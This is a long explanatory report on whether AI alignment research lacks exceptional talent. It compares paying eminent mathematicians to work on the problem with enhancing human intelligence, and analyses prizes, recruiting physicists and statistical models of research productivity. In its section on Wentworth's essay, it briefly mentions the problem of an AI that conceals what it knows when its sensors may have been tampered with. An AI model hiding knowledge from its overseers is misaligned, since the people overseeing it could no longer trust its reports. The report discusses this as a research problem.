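# Recruiting Exceptional Existing Talent or Creating Enhanced Talent for AI Alignment Research

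## What are the two strategies, and what does each assume?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, especially ones more capable than people, reliably do what their makers or humanity intend. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* describes the core problem as designing an AGI "that does stuff humans would want it to do". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Current methods depend on human supervision. People judge what a model produces, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they approve of. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) explains that this stops working once a model surpasses its supervisors, because they can no longer reliably tell good output from bad.

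The worry has recently spread well beyond specialists. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

Some people who share this concern think that alignment lacks exceptional thinkers more than it lacks money or staff. Two strategies follow from that belief. One is to recruit the best living mathematicians, scientists and engineers, with offers large or prestigious enough to draw them away from their present work. The other, enhancement, is to raise human cognitive ability through technology, so that people more capable than today's researchers can work on the problem. Arguments about both strategies often use two other terms. Capabilities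 research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from work that makes them safe. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and someone with "short timelines" expects this soon.

### The size of the field

By one estimate, about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked in September 2025 at organizations in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler of the estimate found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations by web search, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff after visiting its website. For 2022, the same compiler estimated 400 staff, 300 of them technical.

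Such a list misses academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name, and it probably overcounts safety staff at some broad institutes. The count is least certain for the companies. For a Bloomberg column that ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000. The 2025 list has only about 105 at the first three and none at xAI. Glass.ai counted security and users' mental health as safety work, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said its number was too low, though none would provide another figure. The true total may well be several hundred above 1,100.

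### Is exceptional talent what alignment lacks?

Advocates of the two strategies think alignment research lacks a kind of insight that ordinary hiring and funding have not produced. Few people work in the field, but applicants are plentiful. Many of the fellowships that train new safety researchers admit fewer than 3 percent of those who apply, and together these programs expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Philanthropic funders already distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

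Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case most forcefully. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. On its website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they contend that humans are nowhere close to solving alignment and aren't intelligent enough to treat their own belief that they have a solution as good evidence that they do. They compare the situation to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from only thinking you know, yet the alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. Scientists usually survive such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them, but a mistake in aligning a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. For this reason, a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, describes the problem as "likely solvable in principle" but far beyond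 today's researchers "on the first critical try". Their example of the kind of mind they want is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could have made the answer unavoidable.

Soares thinks that larger numbers do not make up for this. Posting as So8res on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that additional researchers help less than proportionally. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and much of the debate over both strategies takes place on its forum. Soares added that it may be that only people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts can see the way to a solution. If so, talent alone is not enough, which is a problem for both recruitment and enhancement.

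*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes the opposing view, describing the alignment of superhuman systems as "an ML [machine learning] problem, one we can do real science on". The essay harshly criticizes how little effort the problem receives, but treats it as one that researchers can make progress on by studying successive models. If so, many competent experimenters might accomplish what proponents of the other strategy expect only from a few extraordinary people.

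Employers have mostly looked for competent experimenters. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) drew on 31 interviews with key figures in the field and found that the large AI companies wanted experienced "iterators", its name for strong empirical researchers, to clear a backlog of experiments. Organizations of 10 to 30 people also wanted communicators and managers. By January 2026, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours were appealing for operations staff and for mid-career managers who could oversee work that people delegate to AI, in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. This evidence is of little use to anyone who thinks employers' current research plans are hopeless, because employers hire for those plans.

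*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the related assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable. Some forecasters expect this, and AI developers have proposed to hand much of the research to AI systems. The paper points to structural barriers facing AI systems, but a barrier that greater intelligence cannot remove would presumably stop a brilliant human as well.

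Other critics reject the starting point. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) treats warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong. It argues that AI amplifies weaknesses societies already have, such as poor preparation for pandemics, and objects to treating AI's contribution to those risks as a problem for alignment to solve.

Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody has measured. *How hard a problem is alignment?* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that divides the possibilities into five levels of difficulty. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, the remedy is much more funding. Clear evidence that alignment is impossible would instead be a reason to stop AI before it reaches human level. Searching for exceptional minds makes most sense if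 the difficulty lies somewhere between these two, so that a large, well-run engineering project would fail but a sufficiently able person could still succeed.

### Recruitment and enhancement

Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023) makes a detailed case for recruitment, with pay on the scale of star athletes' salaries. Others had suggested the idea earlier, in comments he traces back to 2014. His candidates included winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, Nobel laureates, champion programmers, and anyone else leading alignment researchers would choose for a dream team. An earlier title of the proposal used the term "mega-smart", by which he meant people at or above a one-in-a-million level of intelligence. His strategy assumes that people who could solve alignment, or at least advance it a long way, are already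 alive and working on something else.

Standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of spread around an average, help show how rare that level is. IQ tests have an average of 100 and an SD of 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so most people score near the average, and people thin out faster and faster toward the extremes. In a typical city of a million people, about 159,000 would score above 115, one SD over the average. About 23,000 would score above 130, about 1,350 above 145 and 32 above 160. One person would reach 171, which is 4.75 SDs above the average. The whole world would have a little over 8,000 people at that level.

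Strong enhancement means producing people more able than anyone now alive. Its advocates often set the target at seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 205. On a normal distribution, about one person in 780 billion would score that high, and that is nearly a hundred times the world's population. No test can measure such a score, and IQ may not follow a normal distribution that far from the average, so the figure is useful as an indication of how ambitious the goal is but tells us very little about what such a person could do.

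Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalizations and reach the point where the ideas they expect to work do work. They also see an advantage in enhanced people having ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give a machine. They admit that the plan might fail and that the enhanced group might try to seize power, a risk they would limit by enhancing people slowly and designing good institutions around them. Even if enhanced people failed at alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would write better treaties and policies, and that faster progress in ordinary science would weaken the case for rushing toward superhuman AI.

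In *New cause area*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for reprogenetics, technologies that let parents choose or change genes in their future children, for instance by selecting among embryos made by IVF. He uses the term "human intelligence amplification" and avoids "enhancement" because he thinks it presumes an agreed notion of what is better, a presumption he considers central to eugenics. Some readers saw little difference. One replied that reopening any discussion of eugenics drives people out of effective altruism and undermines its work in poorer countries. Another warned that the inventors of a technology do not control how governments and the public use it. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents should make the choice without pressure from the state, and that the technology should be cheap enough for anyone to use.

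### What the comparison turns on

Both strategies assume that the best researchers would achieve much more in alignment than very good ones. If a top mathematician would achieve only slightly more than a very good one, a funder should hire many very good ones instead. Enhancement also assumes that greater ability keeps improving research beyond the range anyone has observed.

Recruiters also have to identify the right people. Medals and competition results show who excelled at mathematics or programming, but alignment may demand different abilities. Terence Tao is the Fields medalist whom advocates of recruitment mention most. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* includes a discussion that distinguishes generating ideas from judging whether they are sound. One participant thinks that judgment is the current bottleneck. Yudkowsky, whom Colbourn quotes at length, doubts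 that funders could recognize good alignment work even after paying for it. Enhancement requires finding genes or treatments that affect the relevant ability, rather than finding rare people, and a higher test score does not necessarily bring better judgment.

Such people may not be willing to move into alignment research. Colbourn accepts that most of his candidates care more about curiosity than money, but he hopes that a large enough sum would help them pursue their own goals, such as founding an institute, and so appeal to them. Enhanced children would be free to choose other careers, such as surgery or composing. Benson-Tilsen insists on a "motivational firewall" between his hopes for humanity and his aims in reprogenetics, so that nobody uses those hopes to justify coercing people. A program that respects this firewall cannot guarantee that any particular share of the people it helps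 to produce will work on alignment.

Those who do move must also do well in a field that is new to them. Colbourn thinks a week with the core readings might be enough preparation, because alignment has no settled paradigm yet. He could be wrong if eminent scientists owe much of their success to knowledge of their own field, because they would leave that knowledge behind. This would be less of a problem for people who started their careers in alignment, enhanced or not.

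The two strategies differ most in timing. Established scientists could begin within months of accepting an offer, while a commenter on *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Benson-Tilsen replies that confidence in short timelines is unwarranted, and that having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would still lower the risk of extinction by perhaps a percentage point. Even so, he ranks a pause or slowdown of AI first. When Colbourn finally published his recruitment proposal in March 2023, he added a note saying that it was probably too late for recruitment to be the best option and that a global moratorium was more urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a halt a precondition, because they think that even a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not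 do it while racing the AI companies.

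## Who has proposed paying top mathematicians millions, and what do critics answer?

Colbourn's basic offer was $5 million for a year of full-time work on alignment, though he considered contracts as short as three months and sums as large as $1 billion. The fellowship would be by invitation only. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted on a "dream team" who were otherwise unlikely to work on the problem.

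The program would begin with a two-week retreat somewhere pleasant, to which fellows could bring their families. They would spend the first week on assigned reading and the second in seminars and at dinners with alignment researchers. The program would then offer those who were still keen a longer sabbatical, with their old jobs kept open for them. If an employer objected, the program could pay the employer too. Colbourn's example was $5 million for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), alongside $10 million for Terence Tao.

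The pay would not depend on results. Fellows could work from home, and nobody would supervise them, because Colbourn thought it silly to manage people cleverer than their managers. They would not have to publish, partly because some findings might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Instead, they would discuss their work in confidence with members of the granting committee.

Colbourn thought the host mattered as much as the money. Eminent scientists might dismiss an offer from a lone cryptocurrency millionaire as crackpot, and that could damage the whole field's reputation. He wanted a famous university to back the fellowship and a top academic, charismatic billionaire or senior official to run it. He was about to publish the proposal in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had been offering large sums for AI safety, and a plan to spend millions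 on salaries suddenly looked inappropriate. By the time he published in March 2023, he had privately approached many people and organizations. A few prominent people were interested, but none would take the idea on. Staff at the main AI safety funders also knew about it, but none of those funders tried even the two-week retreat. Colbourn suspects they feared it could go wrong, for example by drawing brilliant people into capabilities research.

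By then Colbourn's first priority was already a moratorium on AI development. He still held that view in 2024, when he called his fellowship the best idea of 2022 and PauseAI, a campaign for a halt, the best idea of 2024. When a reader with a master's degree from Oxford offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, Colbourn asked for evidence of ability and said there was basically no time left to start a career in the field.

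### Other versions of the idea

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that when AGI was close, developers should pause work on making their systems more powerful. He would then want to assemble a team of the world's best scientists, including Tao. He had mentioned the idea to Tao but "didn't quite tell him the full plan". Colbourn, who called this plan "Avengers assemble", thought the team should meet immediately, at least for a short retreat, because he doubted there would be a clear signal that the right moment had come.

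In June 2022, a user called P. on the forum LessWrong decided to write to both men. P. posted a draft email to Tao, titled "Have you considered working on AI alignment?", and gave other users until June 23 to argue against sending it, which many did. One found the email pushy because it told Tao what was important without giving him a reason to trust the sender's judgment, and thought it should link to technical arguments instead of introductory courses. Another warned that Tao's patience was limited, so each clumsy approach would make the next less likely to succeed. A third worried that the email would set a precedent for strangers to phone famous scientists or turn up at their offices.

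P. then heard that someone with much better chances would soon contact Tao, and turned to Hassabis and to other mathematicians. One candidate was Maxim Kontsevich, who at a 2014 panel with Tao and other eminent colleagues was the only one who thought that AI might match human mathematicians within their lifetimes. He added that working on it might be immoral. Nobody in the thread reported what came of any of this. Two months later, in his discussion *Who would you have on your dream team for solving AGI Alignment?* (2022), Colbourn wrote that as far as he knew, nobody from effective altruism had emailed Tao, although many people had said they would like to have him.

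*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, written before FTX collapsed, differs in aiming more to change opinions about alignment than to produce research. It proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each, or $1 billion in total, to spend three months on alignment, and offering another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers cannot refute. The post predicts that almost none of the thousand would make progress, and treats this as an advantage because those who had tried and failed would find it harder to call alignment an easy problem, as would anyone who heard about it.

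Readers doubted that it would work even on those terms. One expected a thousand people to return with reasons to think they had solved alignment, without having understood what was hard about it. Others pointed out that companies would be reluctant to lose their best staff for three months, and suggested staggering the leave over two years or starting with about 50 influential researchers. A scheme like this is less useful to those who want actual research, but one advantage over Colbourn's is that surveys before and after could show within months whether it had changed anyone's mind.

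In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from late 2025 or after, one participant repeated the complaint behind these proposals, calling it "a crazy problem" that alignment's strategists had failed to win over technically gifted academics. Another replied that the strategists had not been especially competent at strategy either.

### Would people at Tao's level accept?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of such offers, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field. In a comment that P. quoted in the draft letter, he wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he turned up wanting to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about making an offer, his advisers told him that money would not get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that this had already proved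 true of university professors.

Colbourn replied that many people say money doesn't motivate them, but few have had to turn down $100 million for a few months of harmless work. He cited mathematicians who had gone to the technology company Huawei and the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, though he conceded that Huawei's four Fields medalists had stayed close to their earlier research. His best example was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said only an absorbing technical problem would draw him into the field, and then joined OpenAI to work on alignment after a serious offer.

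Yudkowsky and Colbourn both lacked direct evidence about the people in question. Yudkowsky was passing on advice, along with experience of professors less eminent than Tao. Colbourn relied on a few people who had moved, most of them to work that already suited them, and Aaronson had known about alignment for years before OpenAI approached him.

This disagreement would be cheap to settle, because a refused offer costs almost nothing. A funder would learn little about anyone else from one refusal by Tao, so the trial should include a few dozen people. If one in ten were willing, the chance that 30 independent invitations would all be refused is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. Thirty refusals would therefore be fairly strong evidence that Yudkowsky's advisers are right, provided the offers were real and came from a host the recipients respected. An unsolicited email from a stranger would not count,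 since an assistant might delete it unread.

Acceptances would be harder to interpret. Colbourn himself worried about attracting people who saw an easy way to get rich with no expectation of results. His two-week retreat would help, because the reading and argument should show who has become interested. Even at the full rate of $5 million a year, paying 20 guests for two weeks would cost less than $4 million.

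Interest can also change for reasons unrelated to pay. Since these arguments took place, AI has become part of Tao's own subject. In March 2026 he discussed its effect on mathematical research with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, at a UCLA event (OpenAI, 2026). At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he spoke about why his field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In September Willison (2026) quoted his warning that AI was using up the supply of good open problems and might push mathematicians into keeping promising ideas secret. Worrying about the future of mathematics is different from worrying about human extinction, but Tao already spends time on what AI may do, so advice about his interests from 2022 or earlier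 may be out of date.

### Would their work be good, and could a funder tell?

Yudkowsky's second objection would apply even if everyone accepted the offer. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he wrote that a funder cannot give $5 million each to "a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he means that outsiders can easily see their genius. They made their names in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is right, as when other mathematicians check a proof, and they may do less well where mistakes take longer to correct. He also holds it against them that they chose a field in which talent shows, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. And he believes alignment requires a further ability that he cannot describe or teach, one so rare that any given genius probably lacks it.

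Yudkowsky also thinks newcomers would not know where the real difficulties were and could not tell good work from bad. The people paying them could not tell either, unless he evaluated everything himself, which he says he lacks the stamina to do. He thinks the existing field has the same weakness, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise and drown out what little progress there was.

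Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random stranger, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done the reading. He imagines a better-run world in which half the people entering string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. He objects to choosing people by their medals and assuming that paying them will be enough. A commenter in the thread about Tao suggested a search that fits his concession better, among young people who had done impressive technical work but were far less busy and famous.

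Colbourn conceded that Yudkowsky might be right, but thought the matter too important to leave untested and said he would put a significant part of his own wealth into an attempt. He also argued that his panel partly addressed the difficulty of buying expertise without having any, because experienced alignment researchers could choose the fellows on the funder's behalf. He accepted that some fellows would produce clever, irrelevant work that everyone felt obliged to take seriously. He considered this tolerable if it led to more of the best research, and hoped to reduce it by asking fellows to keep Yudkowsky's list in mind.

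The panel is a weaker answer than Colbourn suggests. It would help choose people, but someone must still judge their work, and experts disagree about what is good. A participant in the discussion of *Convincing All Capability Researchers* recalled a long dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, over one of Christiano's proposals for building safe AI. Both were exceptionally able and knew the subject thoroughly, yet neither persuaded the other. A panel containing both might agree on whom to invite but disagree about the quality of the fellows' work.

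A cheap trial could test part of Yudkowsky's second objection. Organizers could ask fellows to write research plans at the end of the retreat, mix these with plans from ordinary applicants, and have researchers from rival schools grade them all independently without seeing the names. If the graders disagreed about which plans were promising, Yudkowsky would be right that a funder has nobody to ask. If they agreed and preferred the fellows' plans, the case for a longer fellowship would be much stronger, though the graders could all be making the same mistake.

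No short trial can show whether eminent newcomers would eventually solve a hard part of alignment, because that could take much longer than Colbourn's single year. A commenter on a later essay about the field's failures pointed out that Einstein needed about ten years to work out one of his early ideas. A trial that ended after 12 months without results would look the same whether the fellows were halfway to an answer or lost.

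### Recruiting physicists instead

That later essay is *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the alignment theorist John Wentworth. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the field rewards the wrong work, and he explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. He calls the problem "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

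Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on the hard problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when its sensors may have been tampered with. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and soon gets results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. Over many such careers, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth adds that people who glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin tend to turn to something easier, then find reasons why the easier work is useful.

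His remedy is to recruit people who can see how to begin. In his experience these are mostly physicists, and they need to be at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", a researcher in the first years after a doctorate. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruism's student clubs, which he says attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He also proposes that the newcomers form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that they do not learn its habits.

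Wentworth is therefore asking for many more people than Colbourn was, at a much lower cost per person. At $100,000 a year each, $5 million would pay 50 physicists instead of one medalist. Some would need little persuading. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a doctoral student in physics volunteered to be an underpaid assistant to anyone with grand theoretical ambitions, and a reader with a Cambridge doctorate in string theory invited offers of funding. The two plans also conflict, because Colbourn wanted leading alignment researchers to select and guide his fellows, while Wentworth would keep his recruits away from most of those researchers.

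Wentworth later explained that he chose physicists more for their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics than for their raw ability, because people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand. If he is right, a medalist who is brilliant in a narrow branch of pure mathematics might be less useful than an ordinary physicist with broad training. He thinks that someone who stayed motivated could in principle learn most of this applied mathematics alone, but that it takes years.

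Wentworth has little evidence that physicists do better. He relies on people he has met, particularly at ILIAD, a 2024 alignment theory conference. One reader asked whether he had ever checked what happens when physics postdocs try the core problems. An ILIAD organizer, whose attendees Wentworth had praised, responded with a parody accusing him of dismissing research he had not followed closely. Another commenter corrected his account of recruitment with figures from MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers. Only about 20 percent of its recent participants were undergraduates, and roughly half were working professionals. These figures suggest that student clubs supply fewer of the field's recruits than he supposed, though they don't show how many participants could have solved problems at the level he wants.

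Others rejected his premise that work on easier problems leads nowhere. One pointed out that several results behind today's language models, including GPT-2, got little respect when they appeared, and that nobody could tell then whether they were a first step or a curiosity. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to reward good alignment research, even if the reward is paid only after the work is done.

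### Paying for results

Yudkowsky would have somewhat more hope, though "not significant hope", if funders credibly promised to pay large rewards for good work once it was done. He would treat advance payments to people who might do good work as a separate matter. With retrospective rewards, funders don't have to predict who will succeed, but someone must still recognize success.

In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an organization associated with effective altruism, spent about 16 hours examining one such scheme, a heavily advertised prize of tens of millions of dollars or more for solving important open questions in alignment. He estimated what it might achieve by comparing it with the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. Another group had guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of these problems,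 so he assumed 7 million hours for all seven over about 20 years. He thought a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. He put all previous work on AI safety at 3.1 million hours, so the prize would add 5 to 6 percent.

A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research. He doubted that people would work much harder for $1 billion than for $100 million, and a $100 million prize would cost about $570 per hour. If the prize did far better than he expected and attracted 1.75 million hours, the hourly cost would drop to $570 for the larger prize or $57 for the smaller one. Colbourn's $5 million would buy perhaps 2,000 hours from one person, at $2,500 per hour.

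These prices are less comparable than they look. A funder pays a salary whatever happens but pays a prize only if somebody wins it, so an unsuccessful contest would cost little beyond administration and advertising. A fellowship also pays for the full attention of someone the panel chose, while a prize might get ten spare hours from a famous mathematician and thousands from people with no chance of winning. Rethink Priorities listed this difference among the reasons very large salaries might be better than prizes. A colleague of the author's added that people for whom money is a major incentive may not be the best researchers, which is close to what Yudkowsky's advisers told him about Tao.

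The author came to doubt the Millennium comparison after an adviser pointed out that mathematicians value those problems for the prestige of solving them, which a new alignment contest would lack. He said this should lower his estimate but did not work out by how much, and he thought existing AI prizes would have been a better starting point. The comparison is also weak because mathematicians were already working on the seven problems before anyone offered $1 million for each, so most of those 7 million hours might have been spent without the prize. The author did not think extra hours alone would justify the expense. He favored a prize only if it had a reasonable chance of producing solutions nobody would otherwise find, or of greatly raising alignment's standing.

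A contest also needs a question with a recognizable answer. Historical prizes have worked best for engineering problems, such as finding a ship's longitude at sea, where everyone could see whether a solution worked. Few outsiders would spend a year trying to satisfy the individual opinions of five alignment researchers. The author therefore preferred tasks close to engineering, but admitted that the field might be too young to agree on the right ones. These tasks would be easiest to judge, but they might leave out the theoretical difficulties that most worry Yudkowsky and Wentworth.

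Some proposals combine payment for time with payment for results. Colbourn considered offering $5 million for a year's work on a well-specified part of the problem and another $5 million for solving it. A commenter in the thread about Tao described paying 100 leading mathematicians and AI researchers $1 million each for a year while they competed for a $100 million reward. The salary would give busy people a reason to start, and the reward would give them a reason to continue after the year ended. For either scheme, someone would first have to write a question that was hard, important and open to newcomers. Choosing that question would require comparing research agendas, and Rethink Priorities cited an estimate that at most five people in the world were doing this.

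## How much more do the best researchers achieve than the rest?

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. The number of people with a given number of papers fell roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 people who had written one paper, about 25 had written two and one had written ten. Three decades later William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found similarly unequal output at large American laboratories. He suggested that publishing research takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop, and that their effects multiply. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would then publish about 25 times as much (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6).

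If Shockley was right, a recruiter should look for the rare people who happen to be strong in all eight of his factors. Enhancement would be harder, because improving only one factor by 50 percent would raise output by 50 percent.

### How much comes from the top 1 percent?

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few cases account for a large share of the total. *How much does performance differ between people?*, which Daniel and Todd wrote for people who recruit within effective altruism, reviews evidence on many kinds of work. Where they found heavy tails, the top 1 percent accounted for between 4 percent and more than 80 percent of the total.

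| Output | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in startups backed by the investor Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, split between coauthors | 51% | 26% |
| Citations to physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers by the same physicists | 24% | 4.0% |

Some of these figures come from curves fitted to the data, not direct counts. The rows also cover different kinds of people. The bestseller figures leave out authors with fewer than six weeks on the list, and the physicists had all published for at least 20 years.

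That choice of whom to count matters a great deal. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) found that among 4 million scientists of all kinds, the top 1 percent received 21 percent of citations in 2015, up from 14 percent in 2000. According to a summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), these scientists had not become more productive when credit for each paper was divided among its coauthors, and their papers had not gained in impact. The top scientists' share of citations can therefore grow by half without them achieving more. One of the two researchers suggested in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* that very large teams might be part of the reason, but said this would need more research.

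Output in ordinary jobs is probably more equal than Daniel and Todd suggest in their review. They estimate that the top 1 percent of cooks and people in similar jobs produce 3.7 percent of output, close to the 4.0 percent of papers written by the top 1 percent of physicists, and conclude that heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions may differ little in practice. The figure for cooks appears to be about double what it should be. It would require the top 1 percent to average 3.7 times the mean, yet in another of their tables even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median. The spread they report implies a share of about 1.8 percent. Daniel and Todd do warn that they had not checked their spreadsheets with full care.

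Many of these shares follow from a single number if output has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply, as in Shockley's account, because their logarithms add up. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The top fraction q of people then produce this share of the total:

share = Φ(σ − z)

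Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the cutoff that only the fraction q exceeds. The formula works because weighting people by their output shifts the whole bell curve right by σ, so more of it lies beyond the cutoff. For the top 1 percent, z is 2.33. If σ is 1, their share of output is Φ(−1.33), or about 9 percent. If σ is 2, it is Φ(−0.33), or about 37 percent.

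If σ is only 0.1, however, the top 1 percent produce 1.3 percent of the total, barely more than an equal share. Mathematicians call every lognormal distribution heavy-tailed, including this one, so knowing that a distribution is heavy-tailed hardly helps a funder decide how much to pay for the best person available. Daniel and Todd accept this and advise asking what share of the total the top 1 or 0.1 percent produce.

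All these numbers describe ex post differences, meaning differences in what people turned out to achieve. Lottery winnings are also very unequal, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning. A recruiter needs ex ante differences, meaning differences that someone could have predicted. In his summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd guesses that ex ante differences are still heavy-tailed in some important fields, including science, but less so than past results suggest.

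### The Q-factor model

The best-known attempt to separate scientists' own contributions from luck is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, then focused on 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap longer than five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

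The researchers first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, a pattern they called the random-impact rule. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of starting out. But when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, they got the same distribution of dates, so the number of papers people wrote at each age was enough to explain it.

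Next they tested whether luck could explain everything. Their simplest model assumed that every paper's impact was drawn at random from the same distribution, so prolific scientists did better only because they published more papers. The model did not fit the data. Prolific physicists' most-cited papers did even better than it predicted, and the most successful papers tended to come from people whose other papers also did well.

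They therefore gave each scientist a personal multiplier, Q:

impact of a paper = Q × p

The luck factor, p, is drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for all scientists. Q stays fixed throughout a career. To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracts a constant for the field and exponentiates the result. A single highly cited paper has little effect on the estimate. If one of a physicist's 50 papers received 2,000 citations instead of 20, the estimate would rise by only about 10 percent.

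Q differed widely even among equally productive people. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. The researchers estimated that someone with a Q of 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers before one could be expected to reach 30 citations, while the best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 10 would be expected to reach about 250 citations. Q was also fairly stable. For 95 percent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

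Luck mattered more for any single paper, though. The logarithm of p had a variance of 0.93, compared with 0.21 for the logarithm of Q, so luck accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between papers. Good and bad luck tend to cancel over a whole career, while Q affects every paper.

A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q has about 2.9 times the median value. That is a poor bargain for someone paying 50 times as much, roughly the ratio of Colbourn's $5 million to a physicist's $100,000. But the advantage grows as the target becomes harder to reach. The following table shows the chance, calculated from the fitted distributions, that a single paper reaches 20 or 200 citations. Only 5 percent of the physicists ever reached 200.

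| Physicist's rank by Q | Chance of 20 citations | Chance of 200 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12% | 0.017% |
| Best in 100 | 47% | 0.68% |
| Best in 10,000 | 72% | 3.5% |

A paper by the best physicist in 100 is four times as likely as one by the median physicist to reach 20 citations, and nearly 40 times as likely to reach 200. If 50 median physicists wrote one paper each, the chance of at least one reaching 200 citations would be 0.9 percent. That is slightly higher than the chance for a single paper by the best physicist in 100, and about a quarter of the chance for one by the best in 10,000. The last row goes beyond the evidence, because the sample contained fewer than 3,000 people and, as Daniel and Todd point out, nobody had compared the lognormal with other heavy-tailed curves that might describe the extremes better.

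Even so, the table shows why people who disagree about alignment can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about talent. Hiring 50 ordinary researchers is a much better use of money than hiring one star if alignment mostly needs many sound papers. If it needs a rare breakthrough, the star may be worth the price, provided the funder can find someone far above even the 99th percentile.

### Does Q measure ability?

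Two of the researchers behind the model described Q differently in the press release *Success can come at any age, according to study* (Singer, 2016). Albert-László Barabási said that it captures "a combination of ability, education, and knowledge". Roberta Sinatra said that it measures how other scientists perceive a scientist's work, rather than the scientist's quality, and could reflect an employer's prestige, a location or a person's gender. According to the paper, the mathematics would be the same under either interpretation.

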